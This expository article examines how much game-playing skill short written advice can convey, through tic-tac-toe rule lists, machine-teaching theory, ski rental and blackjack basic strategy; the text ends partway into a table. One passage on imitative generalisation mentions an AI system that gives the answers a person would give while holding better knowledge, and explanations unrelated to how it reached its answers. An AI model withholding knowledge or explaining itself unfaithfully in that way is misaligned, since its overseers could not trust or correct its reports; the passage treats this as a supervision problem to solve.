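# How much strategic skill can be compressed into short natural-language advice

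## How the value of advice is measured

Strategic advice is written guidance from a skilled player to a less skilled one on how to play a game or act in a game-like situation. Chess primers consist largely of such advice, and so do many of the instructions people now write for language models. Its value is hard to judge in general, because a maxim that helps a beginner may do nothing for a club player, and a winning plan may be longer than anyone is willing to read.

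The question becomes tractable once the setup is fixed. A strong player writes a message to a weak player, limited to perhaps fifty words or a page. The weak player reads it and then plays alone, unable to ask what a phrase meant or what to do in a position the writer never considered. The questions are then how much the message improves the weak player's play and how much the best message of that length could have improved it.

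### The terms

A *policy* gives an action for every situation that can arise in a game. Game theorists usually call this a strategy. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) uses their standard definition, in which a strategy assigns one legal action to each position where it is the player's turn. The simplest way to record a policy is as a table. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes a table made of 287 matchboxes that played tic-tac-toe, with one box for each essentially different position the opening player can meet. Coloured beads in each box stood for the possible moves, and the first bead to roll forward when the operator tilted the box decided the move.

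*Advice* is a message of limited length, given before play, that the reader must apply without further help. "Take the centre square if it is free" is advice. It is far less than a policy because it covers only positions where the centre is free. Once the centre is taken, the reader plays as they would have without the advice. *Situational advice*, such as "play the top right-hand square now", concerns one position or turn.

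The *gap closed* is the score gained from advice, divided by the difference between the reader's unaided score and the best attainable score. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) reports an experiment that gives the numbers needed to calculate it. A learner had eight seconds to steer a robot towards coloured shapes worth −10 to 10 points, while a teacher who could see the values sent text messages between rounds. Learners without a teacher averaged 59 points, and players who could see the values averaged 168. Learners whose teacher wrote to them, and could also see their screen, averaged 100, so the messages closed (100 − 59) / (168 − 59) of the gap, or about 38%. These teachers could write again after every round, which advice in the strict sense does not allow, and a single message at the start might well have closed less of the gap.

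The fraction can be negative if the advice confuses the reader. Calculating it also requires the best attainable score, which nobody knows for most serious games. For those games, researchers instead use the score of an engine, a program that plays the game, usually far better than any person.

*Description length* is the number of bits needed to state a policy or a message in an agreed code. The message "win, block, centre, corner, side" has 32 characters, including spaces and commas, so at eight bits per character its description length is 256 bits.

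An *Elo rating* measures playing strength and can be used to calculate the expected result between two players. Under the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. Advice that raises a player's rating by 100 points would therefore let them score 64% against their former self. Ratings also give a rough idea of how much there is to learn in a game. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) defines a game's depth as the length of the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. Without draws, each link in that chain is about 70 Elo points. The paper notes that "who was born first" is a very deep game by this definition, so a wide range of ratings shows that players differ but not whether anyone could put the difference into words.

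*Exploitability* is how much a policy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with optimal play. An average score can hide this weakness completely. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses rock wins as often as they lose against an opponent who chooses at random, but loses every round to one who notices and plays paper.

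### Rules, advice, moves and examples

The baseline score, measured without advice, should come from a reader who already knows which moves are legal and what counts as winning. A reader who has not understood the rules will improve enormously when told, for example, that three in a row wins, and this improvement could easily be mistaken for the effect of strategic advice.

A recommended move may be worth more than any general maxim on the turn it was written for, but it has no value afterwards. In the robot game, for example, some teachers could see the value of every object but not its colour or shape, so they could not tell the learner that, say, pink circles were good. They wrote about places and what had just happened, in remarks such as "top left corner is the best". Words for position and order made up 19.2% of what they wrote, against 5.3% among teachers who shared the learner's view.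 The learners who received this advice averaged 59 points, the same as learners with no teacher. The advice therefore closed none of the gap, although the remarks may have been true of the round just played.

Advice can also be compared with examples. In the same experiment, other teachers replayed the round while the learner watched. Their learners averaged 98 points when the teacher shared the learner's view and 105 when the teacher did not, which is 36% and 42% of the gap. Written messages achieved 100 points, but with roughly forty pairs to a group and standard deviations between 35 and 52 points, the differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. The groups did differ in what they learned. A learner who watches a teacher collect a pink circle cannot know whether the colour, the shape or the combination made it valuable, and learners taught by demonstration tended to favour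 circles of every colour. Only those who received messages from a teacher with a shared view weighted the combination correctly.

*Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) studied artificial agents that had to devise their own ways of teaching. It predicts that demonstrations may be optimal for simpler tasks, but that language is more robust when the teacher is not very competent.

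### What the reader brings

That study also notes a difficulty in comparing telling with showing among people. Human language comes with many shared conventions and abstractions, and much of its power to teach may come from them. A short word can convey a complex idea because both people have already learned its meaning.

In tic-tac-toe, a fork is a move that gives a player two ways to complete a row on the next turn, only one of which the opponent can block. Scientific American's *The Enduring Appeal of Tic-Tac-Toe* calls this a trap. A reader who knows the term needs only the four words "fork if you can". A reader who doesn't also needs a definition, such as "A fork is a move that leaves you two ways to win next turn", which adds fourteen words, and then has to learn to spot such moves on the board. A reader who already forks whenever possible gains nothing from either version.

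Some evidence suggests that people can appreciate a strategy before they can use it. In *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains*, Siegler and Crowley studied nine-year-olds who completed their own rows and blocked their opponent's but did not yet fork. The children judged forking to be even smarter than their own approach. This suggests that a reader at that level may be ready for the longer explanation, though approving of a fork is much easier than finding one during a game.

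The gap closed and the useful length of a message therefore depend on the class of readers as well as the text, and a figure for one class may be badly wrong for another.

### Tic-tac-toe in full

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to work through completely. Squares 1 to 9 run from left to right and top to bottom, so 5 is the centre and 1, 3, 7 and 9 are the corners. The game is a draw if both sides play well.

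Suppose the reader moves second and has received the five-step list that Cui and colleagues use as an illustration: win, block, centre, corner, side. This is a decision list, so the reader follows the first step that applies. If that step allows several squares, the reader picks one at random.

If the opponent opens in the centre, at 5, the reader has nothing to win or block and cannot have the centre, so takes a corner, say 1. The opponent takes 9, and the reader must again choose a corner, say 3, which threatens to complete the top row. The opponent blocks at 2 and now threatens 8. The reader blocks there, the opponent takes 4 and threatens 6, and the reader blocks again. The opponent fills the last square, 7, and the game is drawn. The opponent's other moves do no better, so a reader who follows the list never loses after a centre opening.

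Suppose the opponent opens in a corner, at 1. The reader correctly takes the centre. As Scientific American explains, the corner is the strongest opening because only one of the eight possible replies avoids a trap. The opponent then takes the opposite corner, 9. The reader has no winning move, nothing to block and no centre to take, so the reader picks a corner at random, either 3 or 7. If the reader plays 3, this threatens 7 along the diagonal, and the opponent blocks there. The opponent now holds 1, 7 and 9 and threatens both 4 and 8, and the reader can stop only one of them. Playing 7 instead of 3 leads to the mirror image of this position, so the reader is certain to lose.

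The reader should have taken a side square. A move to 2, for example, forces the opponent to block at 8, and the game ends in a draw. Swapping the last two steps of the list would not help, because in the game that began in the centre, taking a side square on the reader's second move would have lost. The right choice depends on whether the opponent is about to make a fork, and none of the five steps covers forks.

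If a draw counts as 0 and a loss as −1, a beginner who loses to both of these opponents scores −1 against each. Following the list raises that score to 0 against the opponent who opens in the centre, but leaves it at −1 against the one who takes opposite corners. The list's exploitability is one full point, the same as the beginner's, so by the strictest measure the five words bring no improvement, even though a child who followed them would probably do quite well in the playground. Any report of how much advice helps therefore has to state who the opponents were.

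The well-known repair comes from a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in 1972. Its list has eight rules: win, block, fork, block fork, centre, opposite corner, corner, side. A player who follows them properly never loses, but nearly all the difficulty of following them is in the fourth rule. After the opponent has taken 1 and 9, a fork is possible at either 3 or 7, and the reader cannot occupy both. The full rule takes 34 words, in roughly this form: "If the opponent could fork next turn at one square, take it; if at several, make two in a row so that the opponent must block, but never where that block makes a fork." With this rule written out and a fork defined, the list grows from ten words for an expert to 58 for a novice.

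Garrido Merchán measures what a short set of rules leaves out by the size of the table of exceptions needed to make play perfect, which he calls the residual description length. He had a language model write small game-playing networks directly from the rules of each game. The tic-tac-toe network applied the same eight rules in order of priority, with no lookahead. It needed 80 exceptions to play perfectly, or 1.8% of the 4,520 positions in which a player has a move to make.

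One can encode all these versions in bits. The calculation below uses eight bits for each character of text, four for each move and thirteen to identify each position.

| How the policy is stated | Words | Bits | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps | 5 | 256 | Loses to opposite corners |
| Eight rules, for a reader who can apply them fully | 10 | 536 | Perfect |
| Eight bare rules and 80 exceptions | 10 and a table | 1,896 | Perfect |
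| A move for each of 4,520 positions, in a fixed order | None | 18,080 | Perfect |

Both lists give an answer in every position, so the five steps cover 904 positions per word and the eight rules cover 452. This comparison favours the shorter list because it counts wrong answers as well as right ones. Bit counts can also mislead. The table of 80 exceptions takes 1,360 bits and the 34-word statement of the fourth rule takes nearly as many, 1,336, but a person could memorise the sentence quickly and would never memorise the table. Knowledge that the reader already has shortens the table as well. Michie treated rotated and reflected boards as a single position, and at four bits a move his 287 boxes would take only 1,148 bits for the opening player's half of the game.

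A game's size has little to do with how well it compresses. Dots and Boxes on a small grid has 4,095 positions with a move to make, slightly fewer than tic-tac-toe, but Garrido Merchán's rules for it left 556 exceptions, mainly because it is sometimes right to decline a box. Three-pile Nim, in which players take counters from one pile at a time, needed no exceptions because a single arithmetical rule settles every move. Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim in which a player may also take equal numbers from two piles, needed 57 exceptions for 64 positions. It also has an exact rule, based on the golden ratio, but the network's simple logical units could not express it, although a mathematician could state it in a sentence. The length of the policy here depends on the code used to express it, and when people write for other people, that code is whatever language and concepts the reader understands.

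Ten words of advice are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, but few games can be covered so briefly. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) describes the "strategy ladder", an idea from Lantz and colleagues, in which some games have a winning strategy that is too easy to learn and others have only strategies that are too hard. Most games that people care about fall somewhere in between, and for these it is not known how quickly the returns from longer advice diminish. A second page might add nearly as much as the first or almost nothing. The best form for the advice is also uncertain, since an ordered list, a general principle and a few worked examples may differ greatly in how well they serve the same reader. Each form also assumes that the reader already knows something, though how much is seldom obvious to the writer.

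## What the theory of teaching says about the shortest lesson

Computer scientists have studied how short a lesson can be since at least the early 1990s, in a field now usually called machine teaching. The lesson is usually a set of examples rather than prose, and the learner is idealised and draws every conclusion the examples allow. A person reading a page of advice is very different from this learner, but the theory is still useful because its exact answers for small cases show what makes a message long.

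### Two examples for a row of cards

Suppose each player in a card game holds one card, numbered 1 to 10, and the right policy is to bet with every card from some number upwards. The learner knows the policy has this form but doesn't know the number, so there are eleven candidates, from betting with every card to betting with none. The teacher can teach "bet from 9 upwards" with two labelled examples, "8, don't bet" and "9, bet", because it is the only candidate that agrees with both.

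A *teaching set* for a policy is a set of labelled examples that agrees with that policy and no other candidate. *On the Complexity of Teaching* (Goldman and Kearns, 1995) defines the *teaching dimension* of a class of policies as the size of the smallest teaching set for its hardest-to-teach member. In *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, Liu and Zhu (2015) work out the figures for a cut-off on the numbers 1 to 10. The two extreme policies need one example each, since "10, don't bet" is enough to identify the policy of never betting, and the other nine need two. The teaching dimension is therefore two, and would still be two if the numbers ran to a million.

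*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of locating a cut-off between 0 and 1 to within 0.001. A learner who sees random examples needs about 1,000 of them. A learner who can choose which points to ask about needs about 10, because each answer halves the remaining interval. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, one just below it and one just above, and greater precision does not raise that number.

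Part of the saving comes from counting examples without counting the bits needed to specify them. Counting sentences would hide the length of a message in the same way. With n cards there are n + 1 candidate policies, so a message that can single out any one of them needs about log2 n bits, which is ten bits for a thousand cards and twenty for a million. The teacher uses those bits to specify which two cards to look at. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that descriptions of bounded length can name only finitely many rules, whereas a few examples can pick one from an infinite class, such as all the cut-offs on a continuous line. This is possible because a single point on the line can have infinitely many decimal places.

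The number of examples needed also depends on how the learner uses them. A learner who keeps every candidate that fits the examples can't identify an exact cut-off on a continuous line from a finite lesson, because some candidates always remain between the two nearest examples. Liu and Zhu point out that a learner who settles on the midpoint needs only two examples. Zhu and colleagues give a case where the teacher has to exaggerate to teach a learner that a line through the origin has a slope of 1. A learner who takes examples at face value can learn this from the single point (1, 1). A more cautious learner, who shrinks every estimate towards zero, may need the false point (1, 2) to arrive at 1. If the learner is twice as cautious as the teacher supposed, the same point produces a slope of only two-thirds.

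Chess teachers who tell beginners never to bring the queen out early may be overstating the rule because they expect pupils to under-apply it. A pupil who follows the advice literally then learns the wrong rule. Zhu and colleagues note that a single lesson generally cannot teach many learners perfectly, so the teacher has to decide whether to write for the average learner or the worst.

### What a helpful teacher leaves unsaid

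Now suppose a game has n situations, and the ordinary action is right in all of them or in all but one. There are again n + 1 candidates. If there is an exception, one example of it completes the lesson. If there is none, the teacher has to show all n situations, because any one left out might be the exception. The teaching dimension is therefore n, the largest value possible, even though this is surely one of the simplest classes anyone could want to teach. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) uses this class, in mathematical terms all singletons together with the empty set, to argue that a measure based on the hardest member to teach is often too restrictive.

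The *recursive teaching dimension* deals with the problem by first removing the policies with the smallest teaching sets, then finding teaching sets for the rest as if the removed policies did not exist. This repeats until no policies are left, and the dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used. Here the n policies with an exception are removed first, since each needs only one example. The policy without exceptions is then the only one left and needs no examples, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1 for any n.

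The learner now assumes that the teacher is helpful. If the lesson is empty, the learner infers that there are no exceptions, because a helpful teacher would have pointed one out. The same assumption shortens the lesson about cards. "9, bet" is enough if the learner takes 9 to be the lowest card worth betting.

People generally assume that a list of exceptions is complete, so they already rely on something like this. The assumption saves many words, but it is risky because readers can't tell a careless omission from a deliberate one. A reader of the five-step list for tic-tac-toe could easily conclude that forks don't matter.

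Theorists have to limit this kind of cooperation. If teacher and learner number all the policies and all the situations in advance, they can let the seventh situation stand for the seventh policy, and one example is enough to teach any policy. The usual safeguard, which Goldman and Mathias proposed in 1996, is that a learner who identifies a policy from some examples must still identify it after seeing further true examples of the same policy. Among models that meet this condition and present all the examples at once, *non-clashing teaching* needs the fewest. It requires only that, for any two policies, at least one contradicts an example in the other's lesson.

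Even a very short lesson can be hard to find. In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) studied networks that can be drawn without crossing lines, where the thing to teach is a point and its immediate neighbours. They proved that two examples per lesson are always enough under non-clashing teaching, down from the best earlier bound of five. They also proved that deciding whether one example is enough is NP-complete, which means that no fast general method is known.

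The safeguard against prearranged codes is too strict for written advice, because language is itself a prearranged code. A player who knows the word "fork" has, in effect, already agreed with the writer on a code for that idea. Teaching dimensions apply to a reader who shares with the writer a list of possible policies, and perhaps an order of preference among them, but no vocabulary to describe them.

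### Teaching compared with experience

A class of policies that is easy to learn from random experience might also be easy to teach, and much of the theory is an attempt to prove this. The usual measure of ease of learning is the *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. The number of random examples a learner needs for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to this number. In the card game, the VC dimension is 1. For any single card, some candidates bet and others don't, but no candidate bets with a 4 and declines to bet with a 7, so two cards never show all four patterns. If every combination of answers in n situations is a candidate, the VC dimension is n.

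For finite classes with a VC dimension of 1, Kuhlmann showed in 1999 that the recursive teaching dimension is also 1, as it is in both of the examples above. For a larger VC dimension d, the relationship is still unsettled. One easy bound depends only on the number of candidates, N. The teacher can pick a situation on which the remaining candidates disagree and show the answer that fewer of them give. Each such example removes at least half of them, so only one is left after at most log2 N examples. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (2017), Hu and colleagues proved a bound that depends only on d. With their choice of constants, its leading term is about 39d². The recursive teaching dimension is conjectured to be at most a fixed multiple of d, and Kuhlmann's examples show that this multiple must be at least 1.5.

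*Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) explains why progress has been slow. Every general bound so far rests on the same greedy procedure, which repeatedly adds whichever k examples leave the fewest candidates. The paper constructs classes for which this procedure produces long lessons even though short ones exist, whenever k is a small enough fraction of d. In November 2026, Cai and colleagues still gave d² as the known bound.

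Their own paper settles a related question about *sample compression*. One party has a long list of situations with the correct answers and passes on only a few of them, perhaps with some extra bits. The other party must recover every answer on the original list. For example, if the correct answers are "yes" inside some upright rectangle and "no" outside it, four points are enough, one for each side of the smallest upright rectangle that contains every "yes". Since 2016 the best general bound on the number of examples had been exponential in d. A team of AI agents found the new proof, which shows that about d² log² d examples and d log² d extra bits are enough.

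This resembles the situation of an experienced player who has seen thousands of positions and can pass on a handful. But the theorem covers only the size of the message, not the work needed to choose the examples or reconstruct the answers from them. The receiver has to rebuild a large collection of candidate rules and take a weighted vote among them, which no human reader could do while playing.

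### Counting bits instead of examples

Telle, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2019), in *The teaching size*, measure a lesson by the number of bits needed to write down its examples rather than the number of examples. Their learner receives pairs of inputs and outputs and looks for the shortest program that produces each output from its input within a time limit. The *teaching size* of a rule is the fewest bits needed to write a set of pairs from which this learner finds a program for the rule.

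Telle and colleagues prove that a rule with a teaching dimension of one can have an arbitrarily large teaching size. A program that prints the same very long string whatever the input, for instance, may need only one example, but that example has to contain the whole string.

They also built such a teacher and learner for a language with seven instructions that manipulates strings of 0s and 1s. One of the rules they taught moves the first digit of a string to the end, so that 0100 becomes 1000. A single example always fails to teach this rule, because it also fits a shorter program that skips the first digit, copies the rest, and always prints a 0 at the end (or always a 1, if the example starts with 1). Adding a second example that starts with the other digit, such as 10010 becoming 00101, rules out both programs. Human readers make the same sort of mistake when the only example they see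 also fits a simpler rule.

In the main experiment, the teacher went through 17,252 example sets, each containing at most seven digits in total, which identified 5,062 different programs. Only 663 of the programs could be taught with a single pair, while 2,563 needed two pairs and 1,689 needed three. The example sets were usually smaller than the programs they identified, because the learner finds the program by trying candidates in order of length until one fits. A lesson can therefore be shorter than the rule it teaches when the reader is willing and able to search for the rule.

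### The counting bound

Whatever the code, a message of B bits can select from at most 2^B policies, because it can take only 2^B forms and a given reader turns each form into one policy. Suppose a game has N situations with k actions in each, and any combination of actions might be the right one. Then there are k^N possible policies, and a message that can convey any of them needs at least N log2 k bits. For 1,000 situations, that is 1,000 bits with two actions in each and 2,000 bits with four.

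The same reasoning gives a limit for imperfect play. If each of the N situations has two possible actions, roughly 2^(N·H(e)) policies differ from a given policy in at most a fraction e of the situations, where H(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2(1 − e). The 2^B messages can therefore bring the reader that close to at most 2^(B + N·H(e)) policies. To cover nearly all 2^N policies, B must be at least about N(1 − H(e)). Claude Shannon's theory of communication shows that some codes come close to this limit when N is large.

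The table applies the formula to 1,000 equally important situations. An unaided reader guesses and gets half of them right. The last column is for a plainer message, which gives the correct answer for one situation per bit and leaves the reader to guess the rest.

| Bits sent | Right answers, best code | Gap closed, best code | Gap closed, list of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 37% | 10% |
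| 250 | 79% | 57% | 25% |
| 500 | 89% | 78% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even when a policy has no pattern, the first tenth of the message could in principle close more than a third of the gap. But the writer and reader would need identical books of 2^100 complete policies, and the writer would send the number of the policy that best matched the true one. For a patternless policy, a person can use only something like the list. Each bit of the list helps as much as the one before, unless some situations matter more and the writer puts those first.

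Most policies worth teaching have a pattern. If the 1,000 situations are cards ranked by strength and the right policy is a cut-off, there are 1,001 candidate policies instead of 2^1000, so ten bits are enough to specify the right one. This assumes the reader already knows that the policy is a cut-off. Otherwise, the message must also include that fact.

A reader with good prior guesses can similarly be taught with fewer bits. In an ideal code, naming a policy takes about log2(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the reader gives it. A policy the reader thinks 30% likely takes 1.7 bits, and one at 5% takes 4.3. The limit of 2^B still applies, but the policies most likely to be right now get the short messages. Policies the reader considers far-fetched take more bits than they would for a reader with no opinions. A game whose best play is counter-intuitive should therefore need longer advice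 than an equally regular game whose best play looks natural.

In *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes*, Hernández-Orallo and Telle (2018) build these guesses into the teaching dimension. Their learner picks the most probable candidate that fits the examples so far. In their illustration, a candidate with a prior probability of 0.30 needs no lesson because the learner already favours it, while one at 0.05 needs two examples to rule out its more probable rivals. The classical teaching dimension in effect treats all candidates as equally likely, which they consider unrealistic in many situations. They give the example of a lesson stating that dollars, euros and yen belong to a category and Deutschmarks do not, from which most people gather at once that the category is currencies in use today. Four words are enough because hardly any of the countless other categories that fit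 would occur to anyone.

### One bit about the future

In a separate branch of computer science, researchers count bits of advice directly. An *online algorithm* has to make each decision before later input arrives, like a player who cannot see the next card. Its *advice complexity* is the number of bits it would need from an adviser who can see the whole future to do as well as possible.

The standard illustration is ski rental. Skis cost 1 a day to rent and 10 to buy, and the skier does not know how many days the season will last. A skier who knew would buy at the start of a season of ten days or more and rent throughout a shorter one. A skier who doesn't know can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. At worst the season ends that day, and the skier has spent 19, which is 1.9 times the 10 that would have been enough. No other fixed day for buying has a lower worst-case ratio. Buying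 on the ninth day, for example, can cost 18, twice what renting would have cost.

If an adviser knows how long the season will last, one bit of advice, "buy" or "rent", is enough for the skier to pay the lowest possible price every time. Stating the length of the season might take many bits, but the skier only needs to know whether it is long enough to make buying cheaper than renting.

This is impressive, but the skier has acquired no skill, because the bit describes only this winter. Over a hundred winters, the adviser would have to foresee the weather every time and send a hundred bits. In the terms used for games, this is situational advice, while "Rent for nine days, then buy" is general advice. A skier who follows the general advice will still overspend in some winters, but it never needs repeating, and its writer need not know anything about the weather. "The season here nearly always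 lasts a month" is also general advice, and is much more valuable to someone who lives there. Measurements of advice for a game of chance should therefore use deals or dice rolls that the writer could not have known about. Otherwise, a message that secretly describes the cards to come could be mistaken for brilliant teaching.

### Teaching goals and rewards

Most games involve a sequence of decisions. Programs often learn such games by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions and adjusting to the rewards that follow. Zhu and colleagues describe two ways to teach such a learner. One is to demonstrate a sequence of situations and actions. The other is *reward shaping*, in which the teacher adds artificial rewards along the way to convey a policy quickly while interfering with the true rewards as little as possible.

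A third kind of learner watches demonstrations and infers the demonstrator's goal, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The demonstrator usually just plays well, but a deliberate teacher can pick the demonstrations that make the goal clearest. Zhu and colleagues treat this choice as an optimisation problem, and in 2018 they could cite only initial results. Researchers have since used a learning program as a stand-in for human pupils, for instance to check whether concepts found inside the chess program AlphaZero can be taught.

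Advice can be shorter when the learner infers goals, because a goal is often much shorter to state than the policy that achieves it. In the robot game, a learner who knew that pink circles were good could plan a route through any arrangement of shapes. A reader who can plan therefore needs to know only the goal. Stating the goal helps less in chess, where beginners already know they should give checkmate but cannot see how.

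### Choosing a text by what its reader predicts

All of these models leave open how to find a good text in ordinary language. Beth Barnes describes one way in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021), based on a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The method is to search for a text that a person finds plausible and that lets a reader predict answers that are already known.

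Her example is a collection of labelled photographs of dogs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. The task is to label a second collection, where some huskies are on grass. A neural network trained on the first collection could easily learn that a white lower half means "husky". Imitative generalisation searches instead for written instructions, z, that score highest on

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z).

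P(z) is the probability a person assigns to the instructions z before seeing any data. P(y | x, z) is the probability that a person who has read the instructions assigns to the correct label y for photograph x. The sum runs over all labelled photographs. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with many white pixels at the bottom" predict the first collection equally well, but the first text is far more plausible, so it scores higher. People then use the highest-scoring instructions to label the second collection.

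Barnes proposes training models to imitate people's judgements, because asking people to judge every possible text would take too long. The models learn from comparisons, since people find it easier to say which of two texts is more plausible than to assign a probability to either.

The formula becomes a description length if its signs are reversed and its logarithms are taken to base 2. The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the text for a reader with those prior beliefs, and the second is the number needed to correct the reader's predictions. The trade-off is the same as for a short list of tic-tac-toe rules with a table of exceptions, except that a human reader now determines the code. A less plausible text can still be the better choice. Suppose people consider one text a hundred times more likely than another, which gives it an advantage of 6.6 bits. If the other text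 raises the probability of the correct label from 0.90 to 0.95 on each of a hundred photographs, it gains 7.8 bits and has the shorter total description.

Barnes intends the method for supervising AI systems that have more knowledge than the people in charge of them. People can train such a system only on questions whose answers they can judge. On other questions, it may learn to give the answers a person would give, even when it has the knowledge to give better ones. If that knowledge can be put into a text, people can read it and answer the harder questions themselves, ideally as they would if they had learned from all the data the system learned from. Asking a system to explain its answers is a weaker method, because the explanation may have nothing to do with how it reached them, whereas this text has to be good enough for a human reader to get the answers right.

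Barnes calls this a research proposal rather than an algorithm, and lists several difficulties. Searching over long texts is hard because there is no gradient, meaning no calculation that shows which small change of wording would improve the score. Prompt optimisation, the automated search for instructions to language models, faces the same obstacle. The best text might also be too long for anyone to read, in which case people would need help from other AI systems to use it.

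The objection Barnes considers most serious is that some knowledge may not go into words efficiently. Showing someone a few huskies is probably much easier than describing one, and a text containing everything a vision model knows would be enormous. One alternative is to give people a neural network with written labels on its parts. But someone could label the part that detects snow as a husky detector, and the mislabelled network would do just as well on the original photographs. The only safeguard would be a person's sense that the label is implausible given how the network is wired. As an encouraging case, Barnes cites a team at OpenAI that built visualisations of what the parts of image-recognition networks respond to, and learned a lot about identifying dog breeds by playing with them.

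For a game, the known answers could be the moves an engine rates best in a set of positions. The formula would then give higher scores to advice that helps a reader predict those moves. This is close to what a writer of advice wants, but the formula treats all mistakes as equal. Advice could score well by making the reader confident about hundreds of routine moves, even if it leaves out the rare position where a wrong move loses the game.

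### Readers who make mistakes

In most of this theory, allowing a longer message never hurts, because the writer can still send the shorter one and the reader decodes either perfectly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that current models usually put no limit on a student's memory or computing power. Written advice differs from this theory in at least three ways.

Words are ambiguous, so readers can take different policies from the same advice. One reader might understand "Bet with a strong card" to mean betting with a 6 or higher, and another with a 9 or higher.

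Readers also forget. Tutoring software can plan the timing of reviews as part of the lesson, prompting students when they are about to forget a word. A writer who gives all the advice before play begins cannot remind the reader later.

Finally, readers sometimes misapply rules that they remember and understand. Suppose someone applies each rule correctly 95% of the time, and a game calls on every rule once. They would play 77% of games without a slip if they had five rules, but only 66% if they had eight. The longer list is better only if the three extra rules help more than the additional slips hurt, so advice may have a best length even when every further rule is true and useful.

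Mistakes like these are also a reason to say more than the minimum. In Hernández-Orallo and Telle's illustration, two examples raise the probability of one candidate from a prior of 0.05 to a little over one half, making it the learner's first choice. A third example raises the probability to 0.71. The shortest lesson omits the third example, but that example would help a reader who may have misread one of the first two.

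## Blackjack and poker: how far a handful of rules goes

House rules fix when a blackjack dealer takes another card, so a policy earns the same average result against every dealer, and no opponent can exploit its weaknesses. Mathematicians have also known a nearly optimal policy since 1956. Blackjack is therefore one of the few games people play for money in which we can say fairly precisely how much a player's average result worsens when the advice is shortened.

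### The blackjack table

Each player receives two cards, and the dealer shows one. Number cards count at face value, court cards count as ten, and an ace counts as 1 or 11. The player may *draw* more cards or *stand*. A player who goes over 21 *busts* and loses immediately, even if the dealer later busts too. When the players have finished, the dealer draws on 16 or less and stands on 17 or more, and the higher total wins. With suitable cards, a player can also *double* (double the bet and take exactly one more card) or *split* a pair into two hands with a bet on each. A total is *soft* if it includes an ace counted as 11, and *hard* otherwise.

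Roger Baldwin and three colleagues published the first serious analysis in 1956, using desk calculators. Suppose the player has a total of x, the dealer will finish with T, and the player would have J after drawing. Ford, in *Summary of "The Optimum Strategy in Blackjack"*, gives their formula for the advantage of drawing over standing, which can be rearranged as

2[P(T < J ≤ 21) − P(T < x) − P(T > 21)P(J > 21)] + P(T = J ≤ 21) − P(T = x).

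The dealer never finishes below 17, so P(T < x) and P(T = x) are zero when the player has 16 or less. Drawing is right if 2P(T < J ≤ 21) + P(T = J ≤ 21) is greater than 2P(T > 21)P(J > 21). The player weighs the chance of drawing to a total that beats or ties the dealer against the chance of busting when the dealer would have bust anyway. A dealer who shows a low card busts more often, so the right play with a hard 12 to 16 depends on the dealer's card.

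Players call the resulting table the *basic strategy*. *Blackjack in Holland Casino's* (Van der Genugten, 1995) gives the version for Dutch casinos. It has 100 cells for splitting (ten kinds of pair against ten dealer cards), 40 for doubling and 100 for drawing or standing, each holding a yes or a no. One more entry covers insurance, a side bet the player should always refuse. The table therefore takes 241 bits, or about 30 bytes, but a slightly different layout can change the size considerably. Seamplex, the home page of a blackjack simulator, gives every total its own row, for 36 rows and 360 cells. Since 260 of those cells offer three actions and 100 offer two, this version takes 512 bits.

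Even 512 bits is very little compared with what a perfect player would use, who would also take account of which cards remain in the shoe (the box from which the dealer draws). Van der Genugten puts the number of possible combinations at about 3.7 × 10^14. Ignoring them all hardly increases the player's losses. With a fixed bet, the basic strategy loses about 0.5% of the bet per hand and the best possible play about 0.4%.

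People have to learn the table, though, and Dutch casinos forbid pencil and paper. It is easier in Las Vegas. The mathematician Edward Thorp read the 1956 article before a trip there in 1958 and condensed its main features onto a card that fitted in his palm, according to UCI Libraries' *a winning hand*. The handout *Optimal Blackjack Strategy* gives the whole strategy for American rules in 17 lines, including one for standing on a hard 12 or more if the dealer shows a 4, 5 or 6.

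### What six rules are worth

The gambling analyst Michael Shackleford, known as the Wizard of Odds, promoted the full table for twenty years and concluded that few people have the will to memorise it. He wrote a shorter list, which Easy Vegas' *Blackjack Strategy* prints as six rules in about 36 words. The player stands on a hard 17 or more, on a soft 18 or more, and on a hard 12 to 16 if the dealer shows a 2 to 6. The player doubles on 10 or 11 against a 2 to 9, splits eights, nines and aces, and otherwise draws. The list takes about 1,450 bits at eight bits per character, six times as many as the Dutch table, but it is far easier to remember.

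According to Easy Vegas, using the list instead of the full table costs about half a percentage point under American rules. Van der Genugten's figures allow a comparison under Dutch rules. He simulated the full table and several naive policies, and he lists the cost of choosing the wrong action for every combination of hand and dealer card. Multiplying these costs by how often each mistake would occur gives an estimate for any short list. The listed costs assume that the dealer puts every card back before drawing the next, so the estimates below, shown to one decimal place, may be off by about 0.1. For copying the dealer, this method gives 5.6%, compared with 5.64% in the simulation.

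| Policy at a Dutch table | Rules | Loss, % of bet | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
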